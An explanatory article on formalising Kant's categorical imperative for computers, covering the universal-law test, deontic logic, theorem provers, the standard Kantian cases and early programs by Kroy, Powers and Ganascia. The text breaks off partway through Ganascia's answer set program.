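# Automated Kantian ethics and how its verdicts are checked against expert judgement

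## Kant's universal-law test and the logic used to state it

Automated Kantian ethics is the attempt to state Immanuel Kant's central moral principle in a form from which a computer can derive verdicts on particular actions. Researchers have tried this since 1976, using logics, programs, proof software and, recently, language models. Kant (1724–1804) called the principle the categorical imperative and held that it binds every rational agent, whatever that agent wants. A hypothetical imperative applies only to someone who has a particular goal, as in "If you mean to be in Boston by noon, take the early train."

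Two of Kant's formulations of the categorical imperative matter for automation. The Formula of Universal Law is the rule to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. The Formula of Humanity is the rule never to treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end.

The Formula of Universal Law attracts people who build reasoning systems because it names no particular actions. Most work in machine ethics, which tries to build software capable of moral reasoning, starts from hand-written rules such as "do not lie" or "help others". Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, objects that this assumes people can list their moral intuitions in advance, even though new situations keep producing conflicts and exceptions. If the formula does what Kant claimed for it, a machine needs only a procedure and some facts about the world.

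### Why Kant judges maxims

A maxim is the principle an agent acts on. It includes an act, its purpose and, on some accounts, the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the general form as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. "Borrow money" is not a maxim of this form because it lacks a circumstance and an end. A complete example is "When I am short of money, I will promise to repay a loan, knowing that I cannot, in order to get cash".

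Kant starts from maxims because the effects of an action could have come about some other way, while the principle belongs to the agent. The same behaviour can also rest on different principles. In Olson's example, pollution can be reduced out of duty or for public relations, and a rule about actions alone cannot distinguish the two. However, Kant separates the permissibility of an action from its moral worth, so cutting pollution for publicity may well be permissible and lack only moral worth. A rule against harm that ignores maxims also condemns a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient.

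The Kant scholar Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, argues that the formula tests whether a reason for acting is good enough, so it cannot test a maxim that leaves out the reason. This matters to anyone entering maxims into a program. She discusses the philosopher Paul Dietrichson's case of a mother who resolves to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds at birth. Because the weight is not a recognisable reason for anything, Korsgaard rewrites the maxim as killing babies who cry at night more than average, in order to get enough sleep.

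*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) represents a maxim as a triple of circumstances, act and goal. Olson includes only the act and the purpose, because an agent can tailor circumstances to get the verdict he wants. In Singh's example, a man resolves to lie for easy money whenever his name is John Doe. Few people have that name, so trust would survive if all of them lied, and the maxim passes the test when it plainly should not. Excluding it requires an account of which circumstances are morally relevant, and Singh lists the lack of one as a limitation of the system.

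### The false promise

The universal-law test turns the formula into a procedure. The Stanford entry, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, gives it four steps:

1. State the maxim you propose to act on.
2. Recast it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances must act that way.
3. Ask whether you can even conceive of your maxim in a world with that law.
4. If you can, ask whether you could rationally will to act on it there.

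A maxim that passes all four steps is permissible. What someone "could will" does not depend on what they would like. Olson contrasts this with the Golden Rule, under which people consider what they would want others to do. According to Korsgaard, the result cannot vary with taste because everyone must reach the same conclusions about duty.

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money. He knows that he will never be able to repay a loan, and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. His maxim is to promise falsely when he needs money, in order to get it. If everyone in need of money did the same, by a law of nature, people would know about it, since a regularity without exceptions is hard to miss. A lender who heard such a promise would not believe it (Kant imagines him laughing) and would not lend. The man is therefore willing both a plan to get money by promising falsely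 and a world in which that plan fails.

The maxim on its own contains no contradiction, since people do obtain loans by lying. The conflict appears only when the man holds his maxim together with its universal version, as the words "at the same time" in the formula require. The argument does not depend on a world without loans being unpleasant, though John Stuart Mill read it that way and concluded that Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences. Hegel objected that a world without deposits contains no contradiction. Korsgaard grants this but replies that the agent needs the practice for his own plan while he wills a world that lacks it, so the contradiction concerns him and his plan, whatever one thinks of the practice.

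### Three readings of "contradiction"

Kant's wording leaves open what kind of contradiction he meant. Korsgaard sorts commentators' interpretations into three groups, and suspects that Kant may not have noticed the differences between them.

On the logical reading, the action becomes inconceivable once everyone acts on the maxim. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would end, so the false promiser would have to imagine a world in which he makes a promise but promises do not exist. This reading works well for what Korsgaard calls conventional actions, which exist only as long as people generally follow the rules of some practice. It fails for natural actions such as killing, which depend only on the laws of nature. Killing remains possible however many mothers kill their crying babies, and Korsgaard remarks that such a thing could happen in our own world.

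Dietrichson hoped the fourth step would instead rule out the mother's killing of her child. Korsgaard thinks this misclassifies the duty not to kill a child. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, where the formula appears, Kant uses the fourth step for duties that leave some latitude, and this duty leaves none.

The teleological reading relies on purposes that nature has assigned to actions and instincts. A maxim fails if, as a universal law, it would leave an instinct badly fitted to its purpose. Kant's argument about suicide is the best evidence for this reading: self-love exists to preserve life, so a system of nature in which self-love destroyed life would contradict itself. Killing poses no special problem for this reading, since natural actions can have natural purposes. But the person contemplating suicide does not plan to use the instinct, and nothing commits him to caring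 whether it works. The commentator H. J. Paton replaced nature's purposes with a harmony of human purposes, but his version still requires showing that the harmony needs promises. A programmer using either version would have to supply the list of purposes by hand.

Korsgaard herself defends the practical reading, on which a maxim involves a practical contradiction if its action would no longer achieve its purpose when everyone acted on it. Her main argument comes from Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives. To will an end, as opposed to wishing for it, is to regard yourself as the one who will bring it about, and so to will the means. The false promiser wills his promise as a means to getting cash, but also wills a world in which such a promise would not get him cash. He contradicts himself in the same way as someone who wills an end but refuses the only means to it. The practical reading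 also answers the philosopher F. H. Bradley's objection that "help the poor" contradicts itself because universal help would leave no poor to help. The maxim's purpose is to relieve poverty, and a world without poverty fulfils that purpose.

Korsgaard applies the test to killing by imagining someone who is second in line for a job and considers murdering the rival. If everyone got jobs this way, the murderer would be the next victim and would not keep the job. She calls the example silly but thinks its principle is sound, that to want something is to want to be secure in having it. Singh applies the same principle to the sleepless mother, who could not count on being alive to sleep if all mothers killed loud infants, since her own mother might have killed her. The argument changes the purpose from getting the job to getting and keeping it, and Korsgaard acknowledges that a great deal depends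 on how one describes the purpose. She also admits that the approach does not cover every case. A person who kills for revenge wants an immediate result and no lasting possession, so universal practice would not thwart him. The same holds for someone who commits suicide to escape misery.

Singh and Olson both adopt the practical reading, so their systems have these limits unless another part of the formalisation compensates for them.

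Korsgaard says that the Formula of Humanity easily handles the revenge cases. By "humanity" Kant means the capacities that let people direct themselves by reason, including the capacity to set their own ends. The formula allows some ways of using people. A passenger may use a taxi driver to get across town if the driver could agree to the treatment, for instance because the passenger pays the agreed fare. The lender in Kant's example cannot agree to the false promise, because it works only while he doesn't know it is false.

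### Contradictions in conception and in the will

A maxim that fails the third step of the test produces a contradiction in conception. Avoiding such maxims, such as those that involve making false promises, is a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions to suit the agent's inclinations. A maxim that passes the third step but fails the fourth produces a contradiction in the will. This results in an imperfect duty, such as helping others or developing one's talents. The agent must adopt an end and act on it sometimes and to some extent, but has some choice about when and how.

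A world in which nobody helps anybody is conceivable, and Kant thought the human race might get along in it. But a man who never helps anybody cannot will such a world, because he will sometimes need help and would have deprived himself of it. Korsgaard interprets contradictions in conception and in the will in the same way: universal practice of the maxim thwarts a purpose. In a contradiction in conception, that purpose is part of the maxim itself, while in a contradiction in the will, it belongs to any rational will, such as being effective in pursuing any ends.

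So the fourth step requires a premise about what every rational agent wills, which is hard to get right. Kant claimed that a rational being wills the development of all its talents. The Stanford entry argues that this is unconvincing, given how little time anyone has, and offers a more modest argument: people necessarily will their own happiness, happiness requires that they and others develop some talents, and rational agents will the necessary means to their ends. Korsgaard leaves open exactly which purposes are essential to the will, but a programmer must specify them if the system is to derive imperfect duties.

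### A logic with obligations in it

Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the subject as the study of how such notions affect which conclusions follow from which premises.

Logicians usually explain the operators using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has certain others as neighbours, and "necessarily *p*" is true at a world when *p* is true at all of its neighbours. Deontic logic replaces necessity with obligation. In the simplest version, "*p* is obligatory", written O*p*, is true when *p* is true at all ideal worlds, those where everything is as it ought to be. An action is prohibited when omitting it is obligatory, and permissible when it is not prohibited.

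Conditional duties need more care because of how logicians treat "if". The material conditional *p* → *q* is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, so it is true whenever *p* is false. Written this way, "if you break your promise, you ought to burn down the house" is true of everyone who keeps the promise.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has a neater example, with *k* for keeping a promise and *a* for apologising:

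- You ought to keep your promise: O*k*
- It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise: O(*k* → ¬*a*)
- If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise: ¬*k* → O*a*
- You do not keep it: ¬*k*

These four sentences seem consistent. In standard deontic logic, though, the first two imply O¬*a*, because whatever follows from things that ought to be also ought to be, and the last two imply O*a*. These two conclusions are inconsistent in that logic, so the description of an everyday situation becomes contradictory.

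Singh uses dyadic deontic logic, which has an operator that takes two sentences, written O{*A*|*B*}, meaning that *A* is obligatory in the context *B*. The duty to apologise for breaking a promise becomes O{*a*|¬*k*}. The duty not to apologise applies in the context where you keep the promise, so the two duties no longer conflict. On one common account, O{*A*|*B*} is true when *A* holds at the best of the worlds in which *B* holds. The best worlds overall contain no broken promise, but the best of those that do contain one also contain an apology.

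A theorem prover is software that checks or finds proofs in a formal logic. The user enters definitions, assumptions and a claim. Isabelle/HOL, the prover Singh used, lets users define new logics and can list the facts that a proof relied on. A countermodel finder searches for a countermodel, a small imagined situation in which all the assumptions hold and the claim is false. Finding one shows that the claim does not follow from the assumptions. If neither tool finds anything, the user still does not know whether the claim follows.

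The false promise is a good small example. Let *F* stand for "everyone short of money promises falsely", *B* for "lenders believe such promises" and *L* for "such promises bring in loans". Suppose a user asks for a proof of *F* → ¬*L* with no further assumptions. A countermodel finder can give a counterexample with one borrower and one gullible lender, in which everyone short of money promises falsely and still gets loans. The user then adds two assumptions. The first is *F* → ¬*B*, because nobody believes a kind of promise that is always false. The second is *L* → *B*, because lenders lend only to people they believe. If *F* is true, *B* is false by the first assumption, so *L* is false by the second, which proves *F* → ¬*L*.

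A program that answers "permissible" whenever it finds no contradiction will wrongly permit the false promise if its user forgot to include the assumptions about belief. This error is called permission by default. A vacuous proof causes the opposite error, an unfounded prohibition. If the assumptions cannot all be true, every claim follows from them, and if *F* can never be true, *F* → ¬*L* holds for that reason alone. A countermodel finder can rule out inconsistent assumptions by finding a single situation in which they all hold. Singh used one called Nitpick for this purpose.

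### Which facts, whose intuitions, and what counts as correct

The proof depends on *F* → ¬*B*, a claim about how people come to believe things. Kant's own argument depends on it too. Every system that applies the universal-law test requires such background knowledge, so evaluating a verdict means asking which facts the system's builders supplied and whether other, equally plausible facts would have reversed it.

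It is harder to tell whose moral intuitions have gone into the program. Someone has to decide that being called John Doe is irrelevant, that wanting a job includes wanting to keep it, or that every rational will wants help from others. Any of these decisions might rest on an independent argument or on the builder's prior conviction that the maxim is wrong. Korsgaard insists that the test's notion of rational willing must not already contain moral content, since Kant's argument would otherwise be circular. The same requirement applies to the definitions in a program.

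A prover can show only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Its verdicts can also be checked against the judgement of Kantian philosophers, but this can mean checking that the program follows one philosopher's reading of the test or that it reaches the moral conclusions Kantians accept. The two standards give the same result for the false promise but conflict over killing out of revenge. A program faithful to Korsgaard's practical reading should have trouble finding a contradiction in that case, yet no Kantian would accept "permissible" as the answer.

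## What Kantian philosophers conclude about the standard cases

Kantian philosophers often discuss five cases: making a false promise to get a loan, killing for advantage, never helping anybody, saying something false as a joke, and lying to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. They broadly agree on the verdicts in the first four, though often for incompatible reasons. Most of them reject Kant's own verdict on lying to the murderer.

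### False promising

Kantians agree that the false promise is wrong, whichever reading of the universal-law test they prefer. Korsgaard points out that her three readings are very similar when an action abuses a practice. A program that condemns the false promise has therefore got an easy case right, and we can't tell from its answer which reading it implements.

Kantians still disagree about where the contradiction lies. For Korsgaard, the agent imagines a world in which his maxim is a universal law and finds that his action would defeat his purpose there. O'Neill asks whether everyone could will the maxim, so the agent must be able to adopt it while willing that others do too. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, objects that neither account fully matches Kant's claim that a bad maxim contradicts itself. On her reading, the agent must be able to will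 the maxim as his own principle and, at the same time, as a universal law. She models the contradiction on a person who wills to eat chocolate while also willing that nobody eat it. He wills both A and not-A, a contradiction in the ordinary sense.

Applied to the false promise, her argument runs as follows:

1. The man wills to get money by promising falsely.
2. He also wills his maxim as a universal law.
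3. Everyone in a world with that law would know about it, so nobody there could get money by promising falsely.
4. If you know that one thing necessarily and immediately implies another, then in willing the first you will the second.
5. So the man wills that nobody get money by promising falsely, which contradicts step 1.

Kleingeld says that Kant works out what the law itself implies and does not predict its likely effects from experience. O'Neill lets the agent draw on basic knowledge of human vulnerability and of what normally happens when people act on such maxims. A program built on Kleingeld's reading might need fewer facts, but it would still need some, because Step 3 holds only if lenders refuse promises they know to be false.

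The Formula of Humanity gives the same verdict. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) considers a lender who knows the promise is false but hands over the money anyway because he wants the borrower to have it. She argues that even this lender has not accepted the promise, because he has either given a handout or only pretended to accept. In her view, people cannot agree to an action that works only because they are ignorant or powerless, even if they would not mind it.

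### Killing for advantage

Kantians agree that you may not kill a rival to get his job. As with the sleepless mother, this verdict is hard to derive from the universal-law test.

Korsgaard argues that the murderer would be the next victim, and she also has an argument about social conditions. If every applicant cheated in an entrance examination, the school would stop using the examination to select students. Similarly, if applicants routinely murdered their rivals, the best candidates would not get the jobs, and employers would change how they hire, perhaps by keeping candidates' names secret. This kind of violence exploits a selection method that could not continue if everyone exploited it. The argument does not need to extend the murderer's purpose from getting the job to keeping it, but it relies on a prediction about how employers would respond. Olson's shorter argument about murder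 for money is that everyone else would murder you for the same money.

Barbara Herman instead treats killing as a contradiction in the will. She allows that we can conceive of a world in which people kill whenever it suits them, but argues that agents who must stay alive in order to act cannot will such a world. Korsgaard rejects a similar proposal by Dietrichson, partly because the duty not to kill leaves no latitude. She also objects that in Kant's later work, the duties that come from contradictions in the will are duties of virtue. These concern the ends people hold, and no law can make anyone hold an end, whereas the state may enforce the duty not to murder. Herman's account therefore works only if a contradiction in the will can also support a strict, enforceable duty.

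In a program that follows Korsgaard, killing for a job should fail the third step of the test, and in one that follows Herman, it should fail the fourth. Both programs would print "prohibited", so comparing only their verdicts with expert judgement would not distinguish the two programs.

### Never helping others

Kantians agree that nobody may adopt a principle of never helping anyone. Their arguments all require a premise about rational agents. Korsgaard's is that the will needs to be effective, and O'Neill's is that human agents know they are vulnerable and will often need help to keep acting at all.

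Kleingeld tries to avoid relying on a prediction of future need. She describes the egoist's maxim as giving his own interests limitless priority over everyone else's. If he wills this as a universal law, he wills that others subordinate his interests entirely to theirs, which he cannot will together with his own maxim. However, this argument works only against a very demanding egoist, not against a man who leaves others alone and asks only that they do the same, because he claims no priority over anybody.

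In a footnote that Korsgaard quotes, Kant remarks that many people, like this man, would gladly go without others' help if that excused them from helping. He meant this as an objection to the Golden Rule, which depends on what people would consent to. His own test avoids the objection only if the man could not rationally accept that arrangement, so the case depends on the premise about what a rational will needs.

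Korsgaard also notices that Kant's argument for helping others does not show that a person who never thinks about helping has done anything wrong. Kant imagines someone who considers a maxim of refusing to help and finds that he cannot universalise it, but a person who never considers the question has no such maxim. A program that judges only the maxims its users enter would miss this case too. Korsgaard thinks the Formula of Humanity yields the duty to promote others' happiness more directly.

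### Saying something false as a joke

Korsgaard argues that Kant's ethics can forbid lies without forbidding jokes that contain false statements, because the two have different purposes. A lie usually achieves its purpose by deceiving someone, and it could not deceive anyone if everybody in that context lied. A joke is meant to amuse, and people can still laugh at a story they expect to be false. Jokes would therefore still work if everyone told them, so the maxim passes. The Formula of Humanity does not rule out jokes either, since they do not depend on keeping the listener ignorant.

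Kantians can conclude that joking is permissible in two ways. Some would say that a joke is not a lie, because the speaker does not assert the story. Korsgaard leaves that open and argues that even if a joke counts as a lie, it is a permissible one. The choice affects a program's definitions but not its answer. A prank that works only if the victim believes it is different, because it depends on deception in the same way as a lie. Singh formally proves that joking is permissible, but defines a joke as having a goal that does not require anyone to believe it, so the proof does not cover such pranks.

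### The murderer at the door

In the 1790s the writer and politician Benjamin Constant attacked the view, which he attributed to a German philosopher, that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether your friend was hiding in your house. Constant thought an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible. He argued that duties correspond to rights, so you owe the truth only to someone with a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

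Kant accepted the challenge in a short essay of 1797, "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Love of Humanity". He argued that if you cannot avoid answering, you owe truthfulness to everyone, no matter who is asking, because lies weaken the trust in people's statements on which contracts and rights depend. He added that a liar can be answerable for what follows. Suppose you say that your friend is out, and he has slipped out without your knowing. If the murderer then meets him in the street and kills him, Kant thought others may justly accuse you of causing his death, because if you had told the truth, the neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house.

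In *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, Timmermann (2025) writes that nothing else Kant published has put so many students off his ethics as this essay, and that interpreters have called it "grotesque" and "morally perverse". Most Kantians who discuss the essay argue that its conclusion does not follow from Kant's principles. A minority defend it, and some of them argue that it concerns enforceable duties of right and that critics have misread it as advice about personal virtue.

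Korsgaard argues that the lie to the murderer passes the universal-law test if he hides his intentions. He then expects an honest answer because he supposes that you do not know who he is. The lie would work even if everyone in your position told it. The murderer may know that everyone does this, but he does not think you know you are in that position, so he still believes you. He would still ask even if you had announced in advance that you would say whatever was needed to hide the truth from murderers. Korsgaard concludes that the murderer's own deception has put him in "a morally unprotected position."

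Korsgaard's argument for permitting the lie fails if the murderer announces what he wants, because if everyone lied to declared murderers, he would not believe the answer. She accepts this in a footnote and says that your only recourse is then to refuse to answer, although you may lie if he extorts an answer by force. She also observes that refusing to answer is a poor solution in the original case because it usually arouses suspicion. If the murderer were instead an officer openly hunting for people his government means to kill, a refusal may send him straight into the house. A program that follows her argument should permit a lie to a murderer who hides his purpose but not to one who declares it, and many people would find the second answer as bad as Kant's.

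Even the argument about the hidden murderer has a disputed step. In *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss objects that Korsgaard uses "circumstances" to mean both the fact that you are speaking to a murderer, which the murderer thinks you don't know, and the belief that you are, which is what everyone in her argument acts on. Her argument needs the maxim "lie when you believe you are addressing a murderer", but Pruss thinks the liar's actual maxim is "lie when you are addressing a murderer". If everyone followed that rule without fail, the murderer, who knows what he is, could conclude that any answer was a lie. A user entering this case into a program would have to choose between the two maxims, and the choice can reverse the verdict.

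Korsgaard also finds that the Formula of Humanity gives a stricter answer than the Formula of Universal Law. Since no one can agree to being deceived, all lies are wrong under the Formula of Humanity, including lies to murderers. This counts against Kant's belief that his formulas are equivalent. According to Korsgaard, whatever violates the Formula of Universal Law also violates the Formula of Humanity, but not the reverse.

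Korsgaard's solution is a theory with two levels, modelled on Rawls's distinction between principles for a just society and principles for unjust conditions. The Formula of Humanity describes how to live among people who behave decently. When following it would make you a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and you may depart from it. The Formula of Universal Law applies everywhere and sets the limit on what you may do. She compares this with Kant's laws of war, which aim at peace without requiring a country to surrender to its enemies. She also cites Kant's lectures on ethics, where he calls a lie told to someone who would abuse your honesty "a weapon of defense".

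So far this shows only that you may lie. Most people think you ought to, and Korsgaard gives two reasons for this. You have a duty to help the victim, and you owe it to yourself not to let a murderer use your honesty as a tool. She says a person of good character will lie, but she denies that a person who tells the truth shares in the guilt of the murder. If she is right, a verdict of "permissible" leaves out much of what a Kantian would say about the case.

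Korsgaard's argument also permits lies to people who deceive for good ends. She imagines a philanthropist who poses as a survey-taker to find suitable people to give his money to. You know what he is doing and could lie to get money you do not qualify for. He does not think you know, so your lie would work even if everyone in your position told it. Korsgaard accepts that she cannot show this lie to be impermissible, though she thinks it better to tell the man you know what he is doing.

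### Innocent maxims that fail and wicked ones that pass

Critics of the universal-law test have collected cases in which it seems to give the wrong answer. A false positive is a wicked maxim that passes, and a false negative is an innocent maxim that fails.

Singh's John Doe case is a false positive, meaning that the maxim is wrong but passes the universal-law test. Killing for revenge is also a false positive on the practical reading of that test. Kantians can use the Formula of Humanity to condemn the killing, but a program that implements only the universal-law test cannot condemn it.

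The best-known false negative is a man who plays tennis on Sunday mornings because everyone else is at church and the courts are free. If everyone did the same, the courts would be full and he would not get his game. On Korsgaard's account, the test forbids actions that achieve their purpose only because they are exceptional, and his plan fits that description exactly. Another is the maxim of buying toy trains but never selling them, which O'Neill discusses. If nobody ever sold a toy train, nobody could buy one. *Kant's Categorical Imperative*, a set of lecture slides, gives more examples:

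- A person decides to withdraw all her money from the bank when the stock market index reaches 1,000. No bank could pay every customer at once.
- A person forgoes having children in order to spend her life improving the world for future generations. If everyone did this, there would be no future generations.

Henry Allison, a leading Kant scholar, replies that such examples do not involve genuine maxims. For him, a maxim is a general policy that reflects the agent's ends and interests, and "play tennis at ten on Sunday" is too specific to be one. The general policy might be to play when the courts are quiet. If everyone adopted it, players would spread out over the week, and the policy could still succeed. But requiring general policies makes a program harder to use, since someone must find the policy behind each proposed action before the test can start. That person could also easily choose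 a policy because it gives the answer they want.

The philosopher Wieland instead tries to distinguish innocent coordination from unfair free riding. The tennis player cares about what others prefer and would play at another time if they wanted the court now. A free rider would act the same way whatever others preferred, and Wieland thinks this is what makes free riding unfair. This difference explains why we judge the two cases differently, but a program could use it only if the maxim included what the agent would do if others wanted something else. Neither Singh's format for maxims nor Olson's has a separate place for that.

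Korsgaard's account may already permit the toy-train buyer's maxim. She universalises a maxim over everyone who has the agent's purpose. If that purpose is to build up a collection, shopkeepers do not share it, so they can go on selling trains to collectors who never part with them. The maxim fails only if the universal law covers shopkeepers as well. Kleingeld's reading might permit the tennis player's maxim, because she excludes merely probable consequences, and whether the courts fill up depends on how many courts and players there are. Her reading would not obviously permit the train buyer's maxim if the law covers everyone, since a law that nobody sells trains directly implies that nobody buys them.

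In later work, Allen Wood draws a more radical conclusion from both kinds of counterexample. He doubts that the universal-law test can serve as a general procedure for deciding what to do, and he relies more on Kant's other formulas, though Korsgaard lists one of his early papers among the defences of the logical reading. If his later view is right, a program could apply the test without error and still be a poor guide to what Kantian ethics requires.

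### How settled the debate is

Singh writes in a footnote that Kantian debates about how to define a maxim and how to interpret the Formula of Universal Law are "close to settled", and that her own choices are therefore relatively uncontroversial. She cites one work, a 2012 chapter on Kantian ethics by Kyla Ebels-Duggan. The footnote does not cover verdicts on particular cases.

The claim has some support. Korsgaard's practical reading is very influential, and Kleingeld counts it among the leading interpretations even though she rejects it. But philosophers do not all accept it. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text and that Korsgaard misunderstands the role of natural purposes. Wilson, in *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant’s Ethics*, proposes that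 a maxim passes if, as a universal law, it is consistent with the integrity and effective exercise of rational agency, and claims that this has several advantages over the practical reading. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, applies the test to itself by asking what would happen if everybody used it. Kleingeld's new reading appeared in 2017, five years after the chapter that Singh cites.

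The definition of a maxim is no more settled. Singh says elsewhere in the same paper that Kantians "robustly debate" which circumstances are morally relevant. Olson, who leaves circumstances out, describes philosophers as divided over what "contradiction" means. The claim of near-agreement would be much more accurate about the verdicts on ordinary cases. A programmer can therefore get a fairly reliable list of correct answers for those cases from expert judgement, but no agreed account of how a program should reach them.

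| Case | Usual Kantian verdict | Do Kantians agree on the verdict? | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise to get a loan | Wrong | Agreed | Where the contradiction lies |
| Killing for advantage | Wrong | Agreed | Whether the contradiction is in conception or in the will |
| Killing for revenge | Wrong | Agreed | Whether the universal-law test can show it |
| Never helping anybody | Wrong as a principle | Agreed | Which premise about rational wills the argument needs |
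| Saying something false as a joke | Permissible | Agreed | Whether a joke counts as a lie |
| Sunday tennis; buying but never selling toy trains | Permissible | Agreed | Whether the maxims really fail the test, and why |
| Lying to a murderer who hides his intentions | Permissible, against Kant | Disputed | Which maxim the liar acts on, and which formula applies |
| Lying to a murderer who announces his intentions | No usual verdict; Korsgaard says to refuse to answer | Disputed | Whether refusal is enough when it gives the victim away |

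## Demonstrations in logic programs and causal models

Before Singh applied a theorem prover to Kantian ethics in 2022, researchers mostly supported their formalisations with worked cases. The builder writes down some rules, adds the facts of a case such as the false promise, and shows that the expected verdict follows. This proves that the rules and facts together are enough to produce the verdict, and it makes the builder's assumptions explicit so that others can dispute them. But it can't show that the verdict comes from the categorical imperative, since the builder may have written the verdict into the facts. And because the builder chose the four or five cases, success on them gives little reason to expect correct verdicts on others.

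### Kroy's rule about permissions

The earliest attempt is a 1976 article by the philosopher Moshe Kroy, who used deontic logic to formalise part of the categorical imperative. His rule for the Formula of Universal Law is that if an action is permissible for one person, it is permissible for everyone. With P for "it is permissible that" and *A*(*x*) for "*x* does *A*", the rule is:

P *A*(*x*) → for every *y*, P *A*(*y*)

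Under this rule, a man who thinks that he may promise falsely but others may not has to give up one of those opinions. The rule doesn't determine which one, so he can comply by deciding that everybody may promise falsely. To get a prohibition, a user must first enter that false promising is wrong for somebody, and the rule then extends that judgement to everyone else.

Olson calls Kroy's rule a golden rule. The label fits because the rule does not involve imagining a world where everyone acts on the maxim, and it does not take account of an action's purpose. Someone who wouldn't mind living among liars can keep lying while accepting that everyone else may lie too.

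The rule also depends on careful descriptions of actions. If a surgeon may cut a patient open, the rule implies that everyone may, unless the user includes the surgeon's training and the patient's consent in the description of the action. But the user could also include an arbitrary condition, such as being called John Doe. Singh later tested Kroy's rule alongside her own formalisation.

### Powers's three designs

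Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, first published in 2006, considers three views of how the categorical imperative works and what a computer would need to follow each. He calls them mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency. The essay offers designs but, as Lindner and Bentzen (2018) observe in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, no details of a formalisation or an implementation.

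Under mere consistency, the machine deduces what to do directly from facts. It checks the maxim for a contradiction and classes the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Powers (2005) points out in *Deontological Machine Ethics* that such a test may be vacuous because it forbids only obviously contradictory maxims. It would reject "promise and do not promise" but allow a false promise unless somebody added assumptions about what lenders believe. Powers suggests adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules. Someone must therefore supply these additions, and most of the moral reasoning may lie in choosing them.

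Commonsense practical reasoning uses non-monotonic logic, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, if you hear that Chilly is a bird, you conclude that Chilly flies, but you take it back when you learn that Chilly is a penguin. In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when you add more.

Default reasoning suits the universal-law test quite well. Suppose the machine has the default rule that a lender believes a promise to repay unless there is some reason to think it false. It then concludes that the false promiser will get his money. If we add the universal law that everyone in his position promises falsely, there is a reason to think the promise false, so the machine withdraws its conclusion and the plan fails. But the machine needs a large stock of default rules and some way to choose between them when they conflict.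 For example, people normally believe their friends but doubt someone who is desperate for cash. The default that takes priority determines whether a desperate friend gets the loan, and it may also determine the verdict on the maxim.

Coherency follows the logic of belief revision, the study of how to change a set of beliefs when a new one conflicts with it. The machine compares a proposed maxim with its existing commitments, so it needs a record of them and a policy for which to give up in a conflict. Two machines with different histories could reach different verdicts on the same maxim, and a machine that started with bad commitments could reject a good maxim that doesn't match them. This is hard to reconcile with a principle that Kant thought binds every rational agent in the same way, unless something independent fixes the starting commitments.

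In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers aims only for a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation" and adds that a great many humans may do no better.

### Answer set programming

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia wrote working programs along the lines of the commonsense design. Ganascia (2007), in *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, used answer set programming, in which the programmer lists facts and rules, and software called a solver finds every set of conclusions that fits them. Each set is called an answer set, and a program may have one, several or none.

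Wright, in *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, gives a small example about a court with two laws, one requiring it to punish killers and the other forbidding it to punish minors. The defendant is a minor who has killed someone. With the names written out in full, the program is:

```
killer.
minor.
punish  :- killer, not -punish.
-punish :- minor, not punish.
```

The first two lines are facts. In the other two, the part before ":-" holds if everything after it does. The minus sign and "not" are different kinds of negation. "-punish" means the court ought not to punish, while "not punish" means only that the program gives no grounds for concluding that it should.

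To find an answer set, the solver guesses a set of statements and checks whether the rules produce exactly that set:

1. Guess that the answer is killer, minor and punish.
2. Delete every rule with a "not" condition that the guess contradicts. The last rule requires "not punish", so it goes.
3. Remove the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, which leaves "punish :- killer".
4. Derive everything that follows. The result is killer, minor and punish, which matches the guess.

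The set {killer, minor, -punish} is also an answer set by the same procedure. The guess {killer, minor} fails because both rules remain and give contradictory conclusions. The program allows two consistent ways to settle the case and gives no reason to prefer either.

### How Ganascia's program rejects lying

Ganascia's test case is the murderer at the door, set in occupied France, with a friend hiding in your home and the militia or the Gestapo asking where he is. In slightly simplified notation, with *I* for the speaker, *P* for any person and *S* for either "truth" or "lie", the main rules of his Kantian program are:

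```
maxim(P, S)      :- maxim(I, S).
untrust(P)       :- maxim(P, lie).
trust(P)         :- not untrust(P).
possible_society :- trust(P).
:- not possible_society.
```

The first line universalises my maxim, so everyone adopts whatever maxim I adopt for answering questions. Under the second, I do not trust anyone whose maxim is to lie, and under the third, I trust everybody else. Under the fourth, a society is possible if I can trust at least one person. The last line is a constraint because it has nothing before the ":-", so the solver rejects any answer set in which no society is possible.

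Other rules let me adopt a maxim of telling the truth, a maxim of lying or neither, but not both. Another requires me to answer the question. With Peter and Paul as the other people, this gives three candidates:

| My maxim | What follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | Peter, Paul and I all have the maxim of lying, so I trust nobody and no society is possible | Rejected |
| Tell the truth | Nobody has the maxim of lying, so I trust everyone and a society is possible | Accepted |
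| Neither | A society is possible, but I have no maxim to answer on | Rejected, because I must answer |

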